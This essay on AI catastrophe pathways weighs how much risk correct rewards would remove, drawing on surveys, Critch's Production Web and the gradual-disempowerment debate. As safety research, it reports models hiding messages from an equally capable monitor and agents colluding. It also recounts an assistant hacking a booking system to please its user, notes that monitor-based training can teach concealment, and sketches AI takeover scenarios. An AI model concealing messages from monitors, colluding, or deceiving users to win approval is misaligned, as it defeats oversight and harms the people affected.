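With two companies, the gain has to be between 5 and 10, and the range widens with more companies. Suppose a thousand companies can each gain 0.2 by racing, and each one that races adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of disaster. That added risk is an expected loss of 0.1 for the company itself. Each company therefore does better by racing whatever the others do, but if all thousand race, disaster is certain.

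### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts failures among AI agents by whether the agents have the same goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but still can't work together. To demonstrate this, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. When placed in the same simulated traffic, the two failed to coordinate in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training.

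Each copy had learned the right rule for its own country. A reward that was correct everywhere would penalise blocking the ambulance, but the penalty would help only if the copies trained in mixed traffic. The copies could also avoid blocking it by signalling to each other which way they were going. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating, except when there is no time to communicate.

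The race between the two companies is what Hammond and colleagues call a conflict, meaning any case in which agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. They describe GovSim, a test in which Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. In earlier experiments of this kind, when one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more.

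GovSim shows that capable models can ruin a resource they all depend on. It doesn't show whether correct rewards would have stopped them, since nobody trained the models for the task. Experiments with simpler agents come closer to testing this. When researchers gave the agents an extra motive, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes, they cooperated more, which supports the claim that rewards that take everyone into account can prevent a conflict. But Hammond and colleagues doubt that changing agents' goals will help much where rival companies build the agents independently.

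In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete. German petrol stations began adopting software that adjusts prices automatically in 2017. Margins rose by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with competition. The software apparently learned to avoid undercutting its rivals, which benefited each station's owner at drivers' expense.

Collusion also appears in the laboratory. Motwani and colleagues asked one language model to hide a message for another in innocent-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time, and the older GPT-2 never did. The researchers told the models to hide messages, so the results are evidence that models can do this, but not that they are inclined to. The ability still matters for reward specification because many plans for scoring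 work that is too hard for people to judge have one AI check another, and the scores would no longer be correct if the two colluded.

All of these models are several generations old, and none of the harms came close to a catastrophe. But conflict and collusion, unlike miscoordination, may get worse as AI improves, because they result from agents pursuing their own goals, and more capable agents do that better.

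### The Production Web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how interactions of this kind could end in human extinction. Rival technology companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do nearly all their work, including settling staff disputes. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through almost every industry.

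The most automated companies make deals faster and increasingly trade with each other. Mining, construction and power companies join with robotic factories that can build almost anything, and eventually this "production web" needs nothing from anyone outside it. Its human workers leave with generous retirement packages, and everyone enjoys very cheap goods. Because human-run banks are too slow, the companies switch to their own digital currencies, which leaves regulators without records to trace the transactions.

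By this stage, even worried board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them happy. The courts don't help, because they look for harm to consumers, who are better off than ever. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended to stop, and people can't do without them. The machines gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but the machines don't.

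Critch then changes the details, but people die out in every version. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, some banks automate and governments demand detailed reports. Companies move to countries with looser rules, whose economies boom, and stricter countries relax their rules to keep up. The fastest version begins with free software that bargains on behalf of automated businesses. Early in the second year, these businesses start covering the Earth with factories, each of which produces five more factories a day.

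Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it tends to reach the same end whoever carries out each step. One example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person to leave it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert explains that the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, predicts the outcome better than the conduct of any particular company.

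In the Production Web, competition sustains the process by removing slow producers, including people. So Critch suggests two kinds of remedy and thinks both are arguably necessary. One is to give every system strong preferences against pushing people aside. The other is to reduce competitive pressure and find ways for companies to cooperate more.

Critch tells a similar story about war. Two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons, and each threatens total destruction if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened. Everyone dies whether machines or people control the weapons, because the people would receive the same false report and have the same orders. A more reliable detector would make this less likely, but the mutual threat is as much a cause as the malfunction. Hammond and colleagues describe simulations in which language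 models ran eight imaginary nations. All five models tested escalated in some way, even when the nations started on neutral terms and had peaceful options.

The Production Web assumes that competition is ruthlessly efficient. One reviewer, who considers Critch's post among the most important on AI catastrophe, finds this unconvincing, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can turn against automation. Weaker competition would slow the process and give people more time to intervene, but it would stop the process only if companies that kept people in charge could survive indefinitely.

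### Would faithful advisers stop it?

The story also doesn't show that each company's AI had a correct reward. Each company's real objective is a large set of parameters that training tuned for productive business. The board members die along with everyone else, so their companies can't have been serving their interests well.

Several commenters on Critch's post, including Paul Christiano, considered this the main problem. The *Threat Model Literature Review* reports that commenters thought such failures would no longer threaten human existence if researchers solved "single-single alignment", which means getting one AI system to serve one principal.

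Every board member, shareholder and minister could ask a faithful adviser where the automation was leading and get an honest answer years before the factories became impossible to stop. Almost all of them want to survive, even though they disagree about a great deal else.

An owner could also stay competitive without losing control, by telling a faithful system to earn as much as possible without checking in and then hand over control of the proceeds. The critical essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives an extreme example, in which people shelter in a bunker while their AI delegates compete ferociously above them, then come out and direct whatever the delegates have won. In that case, people would keep control even though AI had replaced them as workers and managers.

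Faithful advisers could also help rivals reach agreements, especially if the rivals meet repeatedly. Suppose the two racing companies face the same choice every year. Each holds back as long as the other does, but if either one races, both race from then on. A company that breaks the truce gains 3 once and then loses 2 every year. Let $\delta$ be how much the company cares about next year compared with this year. Leaving aside the chance that a disaster ends the game, the truce is the better choice if

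$$3<\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta>0.6.$$

So any company that cares about next year at least two-thirds as much as this year should keep the truce, and a faithful adviser would tell it to. The companies could also agree to fine violators. To remove the temptation to race, the fine has to be above 3 if inspectors catch every violation and above 6 if they catch half. Better AI should make inspection easier.

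A truce fails if neither company can tell whether the other is racing, or if a single win is permanent and leaves the loser no chance to retaliate. A fine works only if somebody is strong enough to collect it.

Critch replied in the comments that the central problem is "failing to cooperate on alignment". Even if researchers discover how to make systems faithful, companies still have to use the method. A faithful system that protects its owner's long-term interests may earn less this year than one that doesn't, and a company under enough pressure will choose the one that earns more. Critch therefore expects people to need solutions to both alignment and cooperation.

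The example of the thousand companies strengthens Critch's point. A faithful adviser there would accurately warn its owner that disaster is certain if everyone carries on, but also that the owner's restraint would lower the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. Every owner would then know the danger and still have an incentive to race.

The commenters are right about the Production Web as Critch wrote it, because the boards' ignorance is a large part of why nobody acts in time. Their argument is weaker if the owners understand the danger but can't enforce an agreement. In that case, how much faithful AI would help depends on how many parties have to agree and how well they can check on each other. Two governments with good inspectors have a reasonable chance of enforcing an agreement, much better than thousands of companies that can move to whichever country has the loosest rules.

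### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a wider process they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests largely because they needed people to take part. Businesses needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas needed people to spread them. If AI does all these jobs better, nothing guarantees that these institutions will keep serving people.

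In the economy, people first lose their jobs and then their role in decisions about what to produce. In culture, AI systems make more and more of what people read and watch. A belief that made its followers unproductive, or killed them, used to have trouble spreading. That check disappears once culture no longer depends on human labour. The state becomes an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, in which citizens can vote but have little influence.

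When people lose influence in one area, their losses in others get worse. People with no economic importance have less political influence, and in a culture shaped by AI they may come to believe that handing over more decisions is wise. Organisations that keep making their own decisions lose ground to those that hand them to AI. All of this can happen without any AI system seeking power, as in Christiano's story about optimising whatever is easy to measure.

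*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that every convincing version of the argument either depends on misaligned AI or leaves some people in control. It predicts that even if nobody earns a wage, people will own the machines and collect the income from them. If AI systems earn money themselves, governments can tax it heavily. People will also still be the audience for culture, and those who choose what helps them flourish will do visibly better, so others will copy them. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and with honest superhuman advice they would foresee their own loss of power and have strong reason to agree to stop it.

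Each of these protections is weaker than it looks. Owning shares helps only as long as a state enforces ownership, and a person who loses their savings and can't work has no way to recover. Audiences choose what to watch, but culture shapes what they want, so whoever produces most of it influences demand as well as supply. Leaders may knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as great wealth and power for a century, after which their AI takes over, and each leader who accepts makes it harder for the others to refuse.

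Being in charge in name only is not much protection either. Britain still collects customs duties in the name of a king who has no say in how the government spends them. But British kings lost their power partly by force. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost the throne in a revolution, so the history fits a violent takeover at least as well as gradual disempowerment.

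The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite alignment being solved is ten times less likely than either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power in a few people. This guess comes from rough notes based on a couple of days' thought, so it deserves little weight. More importantly, the critic agrees that competition could leave a few owners in control and everyone else permanently without a say, even if nobody plots to seize power. This report counts that outcome as a catastrophe, just as it does a coup.

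The critic also expects people to have time to respond, because the process is slow and millions of AI systems could be researching alignment in the meantime. Those systems would be either faithful enough to make steady progress or unfaithful enough to sabotage the work, in which case the danger is ordinary misalignment. That is a good reason to doubt that slightly unfaithful AI would persist for decades. The argument doesn't help much if the systems are faithful but people can't overrule them without serious losses. An AI that always shuts down on request offers little protection once the food supply depends on it, or once any company that shuts one down loses its market to a competitor.

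The critic also constructs the most convincing version of the argument. In this version, around twenty companies build advanced AI, and several blocs of countries compete. Systems that flatter their users and play down long-term risks sell best. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, for example that the distant future doesn't matter or that AI systems deserve to pursue their own projects. Honest AI is available, but most people don't want it and dismiss those who use it as snobs or alarmists. The cautious minority invests less in AI, so its share of the world's wealth shrinks.

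Flattering systems are the best counterexample to the claim that faithful advisers would save everyone, because honest advice protects only people who are willing to listen to it. Whether these systems have correct rewards depends on what counts as a user's wishes. They give people what they ask for, but not what those people would want if they understood the consequences. A reward that matched users' informed wishes would prevent much of the damage, but customers might well refuse to buy a system trained on it.

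Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection, from sociology, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, pointing out that such accounts include every feedback that makes things worse and none that makes them better. The people in them never organise a serious opposition as disaster approaches. In reality, how people respond to AI will depend on what they think it means for them. Jedlička borrows a comparison from Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which a new technology opens a door but people still decide whether to walk through it.

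Jedlička is right that a forecast shouldn't leave out resistance. Strikes, elections and bans could interrupt the process, and the more people stand to lose, the more of them will resist. But resistance doesn't necessarily protect people. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause some of the most serious upheavals, and a country that bans automation may lose the industry to its neighbours.

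Handing decisions to AI is dangerous when people can't reverse the handover, but it isn't a loss in itself. Faithful AI could make better decisions than people do in many areas, and the critic thinks that refusing its help could be a grave mistake. A government that lets AI run its tax office has lost nothing permanently if voters can still change the rules and officials can still make the system follow them.

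### Specification gaming or structural risk?

The DeepMind reviewers classified the Production Web as specification gaming in 2022, but it is a structural risk by the definition Shah and colleagues gave in 2025. If one company had installed a perfectly aligned system, that company would have lost business to the others, and the web would have grown without it.

Specification gaming describes what each system did, which was to pursue production at the expense of what people wanted. The structural definition is about what would have prevented the harm, but it covers changes to only one system at a time. We can't tell from either label what would happen if every reward in the story were correct, which depends on the principal.

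If every reward is correct for the company's owner, the companies stop misleading their boards, and the owners get the honest warning they lacked, which closes one route to extinction. But each company can still profit from damage that falls mostly on everyone else, and companies that show restraint still lose out in the market, so the structural label fits this case better. If every reward is correct for humanity, no system is rewarded for using up the oxygen, which supports the 2022 label of specification gaming. But competition continues, and an owner can gain an advantage by replacing a system that serves humanity with one that serves only the owner. The 2022 label holds only if something prevents owners from doing that.

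Correcting one system's reward can reduce the risk more when there are fewer competitors. In the two-company race, giving one adviser a reward that is correct for everyone lowers the chance of disaster from 10% to 5%. Among a thousand companies, the same change lowers it from 100% to 99.9%. As the number of competitors grows, preventing disaster depends more on rules that apply to all of them.

### Verdicts

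The table's verdicts apply when every reward is correct in every situation and every system has learned to pursue what its reward favours. If we assumed only that the training feedback was correct, a system could also learn the wrong goal, so none of the verdicts would improve.

| Scenario | Correct for each system's owner | Correct for humanity in every system | What the second verdict depends on |
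|---|---|---|---|
| Race between two companies | Not prevented | Prevented | Both companies follow their advisers, as the example assumes |
| Production Web | Partly prevented | Partly prevented | Owners can't switch to systems that serve only them |
| War started by a false alarm | Not prevented | Partly prevented | The system, and not a person with orders to retaliate, makes the decision |
| Gradual disempowerment | Partly prevented | Partly prevented | People keep using such systems and can still overrule them |

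## How much of the total risk would correct rewards remove?

Correct rewards would prevent some of the catastrophes described so far and make no difference to others. The share of the total risk that they would remove is

$$\frac{P_{\text{now}}-P_{\text{correct}}}{P_{\text{now}}},$$

where $P_{\text{now}}$ is the probability of an AI catastrophe as things stand, and $P_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability if every reward were correct and nothing else changed. If the probability fell from 10% to 6%, correct rewards would have removed 40% of the risk.

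Counting scenarios doesn't measure how much of the total risk correct rewards would remove, because a likely scenario and a very unlikely one each count once, and the count depends on how people group them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists several published groupings. One divides risk into bad actors, systemic risks and rogue AI. Another divides it into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Rogue AI is a third of the first list and a quarter of the second, although the danger is the same.

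### A worked example

All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in five independent ways. A bad reward alone, a badly learned goal despite a correct reward, misuse, and structural risk each have a 3% chance of causing one. The fifth way, a flawed reward combined with bad generalisation, has a 4% chance. Humanity is the principal, and "correct" means correct training feedback.

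The world avoids catastrophe only if it avoids all five, so the total risk is

$$1-0.97^4\times 0.96\approx 15.0\%.$$

This is slightly less than 16%, the sum of the five probabilities, because in some futures more than one pathway would have led to catastrophe.

Correct rewards remove the risk from bad rewards alone. In the mixed pathway, which involves both a bad reward and a badly learned goal, they prevent catastrophe if both causes are needed. If either cause is enough, the badly learned goal still leads to catastrophe and the 4% remains.

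| Pathway | Now | Correct rewards, if the mixed pathway needs both causes | Correct rewards, if either cause is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reward alone | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Bad goal despite a correct reward | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Misuse | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Structural risk | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Mixed | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| **Total risk** | 15.0% | 8.7% | 12.4% |
| **Share removed** | | 42% | 18% |

Shah's planner, Carlsmith's argument and Cotra's story about Alex all still work with only one of the two causes, which supports the lower figure. The true value for such scenarios is probably in between, because correct rewards would still make some of them less likely.

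Adding up the shares of risk that different fixes would remove is also misleading when causes overlap. Suppose engineers found a way to make every system learn exactly the goal that its reward favoured. In this example, that fix and correct rewards would each remove the same share alone, and together they would remove 61%. If the mixed pathway needs both causes, the separate shares add up to 84%, because both include the mixed catastrophes. If either cause is enough, they add up to only 35%, because neither fix prevents the mixed catastrophes by itself. In that case, correct rewards would remove 18% of the original risk if they came first, but 43% if engineers had already made systems learn the right goals from their rewards.

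The share of the risk that correct rewards would remove also depends on the size of the total. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom from AI at 99% or more. If a 99% risk came from two independent pathways of 90% each, closing one would leave a 90% risk and remove only about 9% of the total.

### What researchers thought in 2020

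In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 people working on AI safety and governance which pathways they considered most likely, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category.

The verdicts below take humanity as the principal and are the same for correct training feedback and for a reward that is correct everywhere.

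| Scenario | What happens | With correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Prevented if the goals came from a bad reward, otherwise not prevented |
| "What failure looks like", first part | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some of their influence | Prevented |
| "What failure looks like", second part | AIs that training accidentally taught to seek influence fail catastrophically | Not prevented |
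| War | People fight a war that developments in AI caused or made worse | Partly prevented, where AI systems can refuse to take part |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe | Partly prevented |

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for the rest. The averages were 15% to 18% for the five and 25% for the rest. "Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny than the other scenarios, but respondents did not consider it much more likely. This is another reason not to judge a danger by how much people have written about it.

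The five named scenarios got similar average probabilities, so each accounts for about a fifth of their total. Correct rewards would prevent one of the five and might also prevent "Superintelligence". If the unnamed scenarios divide in the same way, and we ignore the partial effects on war and misuse, correct rewards would remove roughly 20% to 40% of the risk. This result is similar to the invented example only by coincidence.

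The range widens to roughly 15% to 60% if correct rewards could prevent anywhere from none to all of the unnamed scenarios. They seem unlikely to prevent all of them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* covers the scenarios from a survey by Clarke and colleagues that don't involve an AI takeover. Its examples include aligned AIs fighting a war of extinction, AI tools that make a totalitarian state permanently stable, and terrorists who quickly and secretly develop superweapons.

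Respondents also disagreed a great deal, which the averages don't show. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three of the options 10% or less. A respondent who put 70% on the first part of "What failure looks like" should expect correct rewards to remove most of the risk, whereas one who put 70% on misuse should expect them to remove little. Respondents rated their confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

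Clarke and colleagues warned that their scenarios overlap. The description of "Superintelligence" doesn't explain why the AI has hostile goals, so we can't tell from the answers whether the cause is a bad reward or a badly learned goal. Clarke and colleagues also counted any catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this could include a nuclear war in a world without AGI, if an aligned AGI would have prevented it. The researchers had intended to include such cases but agreed that they should have made this clear.

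### Newer estimates

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons, and can then revise their answers. The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to late 2030, first assuming that companies and governments added no new safeguards, then that they added practical, cost-effective ones. The table shows the average estimated probability of a catastrophic outcome for five of these risks.

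| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Each percentage is the probability of one risk, not its share of a total. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of at least 10%, so those alone would add up to at least 180%. The categories overlap heavily, since an AI with dangerous capabilities could cause harm through misuse, misalignment or an accident. One expert changed their estimate for competition after deciding that it could lead to quite severe disasters, including some that result from cutting corners on safety. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the probability that at least one of the catastrophes would happen.

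They also set the bar for a catastrophe at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, which is much lower than human extinction or an irreversible loss of control. In forecasting tournaments that set the bar at 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. A risk likely to cause $100 billion in damage is not necessarily likely to end civilisation, so the risks could rank quite differently for the worst outcomes.

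The row for misaligned AI is the most relevant to rewards, but its definition mentions both reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation. The fall from about 17% to 9% reflects whatever safeguards each expert had in mind, and better rewards were at most one of them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the same study, adds that guardrails on AI models alone may do little about risks from competition or market concentration.

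The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a stricter definition, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In May and June 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% for one related to AI and 15% for one from any cause.

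The institute also divided each respondent's estimate of the AI risk by their estimate of the total risk. The median expert attributed 67% of the total to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. The same method would give the share due to bad rewards, but the institute didn't ask respondents to break down the AI risk by cause. It did ask what might cause a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Respondents most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fewer named deliberate use of AI as a weapon. As the power-grid example showed, an error in infrastructure doesn't have to come from a bad reward.

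The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, divides the risks into three groups. More than 100 experts wrote it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, malicious use ranges from crime and manipulation to cyberattacks and biological or chemical attacks; malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control; and systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy. According to ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*, expert opinion on loss of control varies greatly, and some experts consider it implausible. Misaligned goals make loss of control more likely, but that category again includes both bad rewards and badly learned goals.

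None of these sources gives a figure for bad rewards alone. Carlsmith's estimate and Shah's 20-to-1 odds don't supply one either.

### When closing one pathway changes another

The calculation so far assumes that correct rewards would leave everything else unchanged, but people would probably use AI differently if it became more reliable. For example, once a correct reward has stopped the power-grid system from hiding outages by cutting off the meters, the utility might let it run overnight without an engineer on duty, and other utilities might buy it. If the system has also learned to protect its reserves at the expense of homes, that goal could then do more damage. The system would also be more worth stealing, and people would find it harder to manage without it.

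In the worked example, if the mixed pathway needs both causes, correct rewards leave three pathways of 3% each. If wider use raises each of these to 5%, the total is 14.3%, and correct rewards have removed only 5% of the original risk instead of 42%. If either cause is enough for the mixed pathway, the benefit disappears once each remaining risk grows by slightly less than a quarter.

The size of the effect is unknown. The Forecasting Research Institute's results suggest that the pace of progress matters a lot: the median expert considered an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Both optimists and pessimists reasoned that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. Correct rewards might speed up progress, since engineers could train AI on work that they can't yet score reliably. But the forecasts compare a world where AI is a capable assistant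 with one where it matches or surpasses the best people at everything, and correct rewards alone would hardly make that much difference.

Correct rewards could also remove useful warnings. Some of the institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A visible accident caused by a badly rewarded system is such a warning. With fewer of these accidents, the first serious failure might come from a system that had been hiding its goal.

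Correct rewards could also have helpful side effects. Engineers who no longer had to patch rewards could spend the time on security or on finding badly learned goals, and more reliable AI could help them. Measures aimed at other pathways can also reduce misalignment. When a reader tried to match each of the 2020 scenarios to a field of research, a member of the survey team replied that some kinds of cooperation would make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. With misalignment and misuse, however, reducing one risk can increase the other.

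The order of events also matters. The Future Fund, a charitable fund, estimated that loss of control has a 15% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a forum post, argues that people will be able to do great harm with weaker AI before then, so the 15% applies only if humanity survives that period. A commenter replied that misuse would have to be an existential catastrophe itself to stop humanity from facing the later danger.

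The commenter is right, and this limits how much the order can matter. If misuse had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe first, the 15% would fall only to 13.5%. The post puts the overall risk from misalignment well below 5%. Misuse alone could reduce it that far only if it had more than a two-thirds chance of causing a catastrophe first. The post relies on other effects too, such as safeguards against misuse that also help with alignment, and bans that slow research.

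### Is any percentage meaningful?

One reason to reject all such figures is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with medicine. Doctors who test a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to detect it. With advanced AI, analysts may not have imagined some of the relevant events, and probabilities lose much of their meaning when the possible outcomes are unknown. The 2020 survey offers some support, since its catch-all category got a higher median than any named scenario, and most of the scenarios that respondents described in that category had never appeared in public.

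The pathways may also be impossible to separate. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a sudden AI takeover with an accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds. A bad reward might cause one disruption, and an attack or a price war another. Asking what percentage of the catastrophe came from the reward would then make little sense, although one could still ask whether the catastrophe would have happened without it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagreed about a similar problem. Some forecasters thought AI was becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others saw the main non-AI dangers as separate. Sienicki and Sienicki, who don't estimate a probability, warn that even when a safeguard blocks one pathway, analysts have to examine alternative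 routes and shared weaknesses before claiming anything about the overall risk.

Carpenter and colleagues nevertheless want analysts to make estimates, one detailed scenario at a time. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, with the location, amount of material and wind specified. For AI, one group would write scenarios in this much detail, and independent insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. They would repeat the process as new dangers emerged. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to reduce excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because an implausible story is easier to recognise once someone has worked out the details.

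Rough estimates of these shares are useful for a similar reason. Anyone who divides money between reward specification, security and international agreements is already judging how much each can achieve, and writing down the numbers lets other people challenge that judgement. The estimates don't have to be precise. Going by the average views of the 2020 respondents, correct rewards could remove 90% of the risk only if they prevented most catastrophes from war and misuse, which is implausible. For the reduction to be close to zero, wider use of AI would have to cancel the benefit, or the respondents would have to be badly wrong about people losing influence to systems that pursue what is easy to measure. To narrow the range between those extremes, it would be most valuable to find out how often a flawed reward and a badly learned goal are each enough to cause a catastrophe, since changing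 that assumption alone lowered the answer in the worked example from 42% to 18%.

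## How far do research programmes on specification reach?

Nobody can give engineers a correct reward, so the practical benefit depends on how close research can bring them to one. Most programmes on reward specification aim at correct training feedback. Some help people express what they want, and others help them judge work they can't check unaided. A few also seem to influence which goals a model learns, but very little research addresses competition between the owners of AI systems.

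### Learning from people's choices

Engineers used to write reward functions by hand. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recalls how difficult this was for self-driving cars. Crossing a double line is illegal in California, but sometimes a car should do it, and it is hard to write a rule for when.

Researchers therefore began to learn rewards from people. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual three stages. Engineers train a language model to imitate answers that people wrote. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score highly on the reward model. If two answers $y$ and $y'$ have scores $r(y)$ and $r(y')$, the predicted chance that a person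 prefers $y$ is

$$P(y\succ y')=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')}}.$$

An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher about 88%.

Training on human ratings spares people from having to put their wishes into words, but it doesn't help when the raters are wrong. In one of Dragan's examples, a user asks an assistant for a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces somebody else's name with the user's. The user sees a confirmed reservation and gives a thumbs-up. Dragan also cites an experiment on tasks where researchers knew the true reward. Training on human ratings made the model look better to its raters while its real performance got worse.

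*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that needs far fewer ratings. In the standard method, the original model writes all the answers for comparison, and its training starts only after the comparisons are finished. The new method updates both the language model and the reward model after every 64 comparisons, so the answers come from a recent version of the language model. The reward model also estimates its own uncertainty, which helps the method choose informative pairs of answers. On a version of Google's Gemma model with about nine billion weights, the new method used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the standard method with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues expect a million comparisons with the new method to match a billion with the standard one, but this is an extrapolation.

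A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human choices, made these comparisons in place of human raters and also judged the final results. So the experiment shows that a model can learn a rater's preferences from far less data, but not that the preferences are right. If the rater had a blind spot, the model would learn that from less data too. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) adds that when data are scarce, training can steer a model away from unfamiliar answers before anyone finds out that some of them are better.

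*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* recommends updating the reward while the system is at work, and suggests three ways to do it. People could correct the behaviour they see, the system could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, or it could learn from its surroundings. Dragan gives the example of a robot cleaning a room that contains a house of cards. That the cards are still standing suggests somebody cares about them.

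Asghari and colleagues updated their reward between short written answers, which a rater can judge at once. The effects of a change to power-grid software may take months to appear, and by then the AI system may have made many more changes. The March paper leaves open when continual updating would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### Writing the rules down

Thousands of raters may disagree, and possibly none of them knows why the company wants a particular answer. A constitution, or model specification, puts the company's standard in writing. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and AI feedback based on those principles then supplies the reward. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason through a written safety specification before it answers.

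Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) points out that such a document also gives testers something to measure a model against. Without one, a developer can claim that almost any odd behaviour was intended.

Explaining the reasons for a rule seems to help. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, cites a 2026 report by Anthropic researchers that documents explaining why a model should behave well improved its behaviour on unfamiliar tests more than examples of good behaviour did. Some of the benefit survived later reinforcement learning.

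Models still comply imperfectly with written specifications. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested two models on the company's own specification. Where neither model refused to answer, the one with standard training averaged 0.792 out of 1, and the one with extra training in good behaviour averaged 0.808. A written rule also has to be interpreted, and in practice the model interprets it. Arb Research lists the critique that a very capable model may think about its own goals and discover that they don't match the document.

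### Judging work that people can't check

A reward based on results gives full credit to a correct answer even if the model cheated to reach it. Engineers can score each step instead. In MONA, DeepMind's version for agents, an overseer approves each action based on where it is likely to lead, and later results don't affect the reward for earlier steps. This removes the incentive for tricks that would earn reward only several steps later.

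The checker has to be very reliable. If it judges each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it judges every step correctly in about 82% of 20-step solutions and about 13% of 200-step solutions. Scoring a model's private reasoning carries another risk. Shah and colleagues warn that training on a monitor's verdicts could teach a system to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

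Debate reduces how much a person has to check. Suppose one AI presents a 1,024-step argument that a new grid controller is safe, and a second AI disputes it. The second AI says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, an engineer has only one step to check. Amplification divides a hard question into easier ones, which people answer with AI help, and then trains a model on the combined answers. Both methods are meant to narrow the gap between what a system can do and what its overseers can judge. DeepMind's safety plan depends on closing this gap because Shah and colleagues see no reason for AI abilities to stop at the human level.

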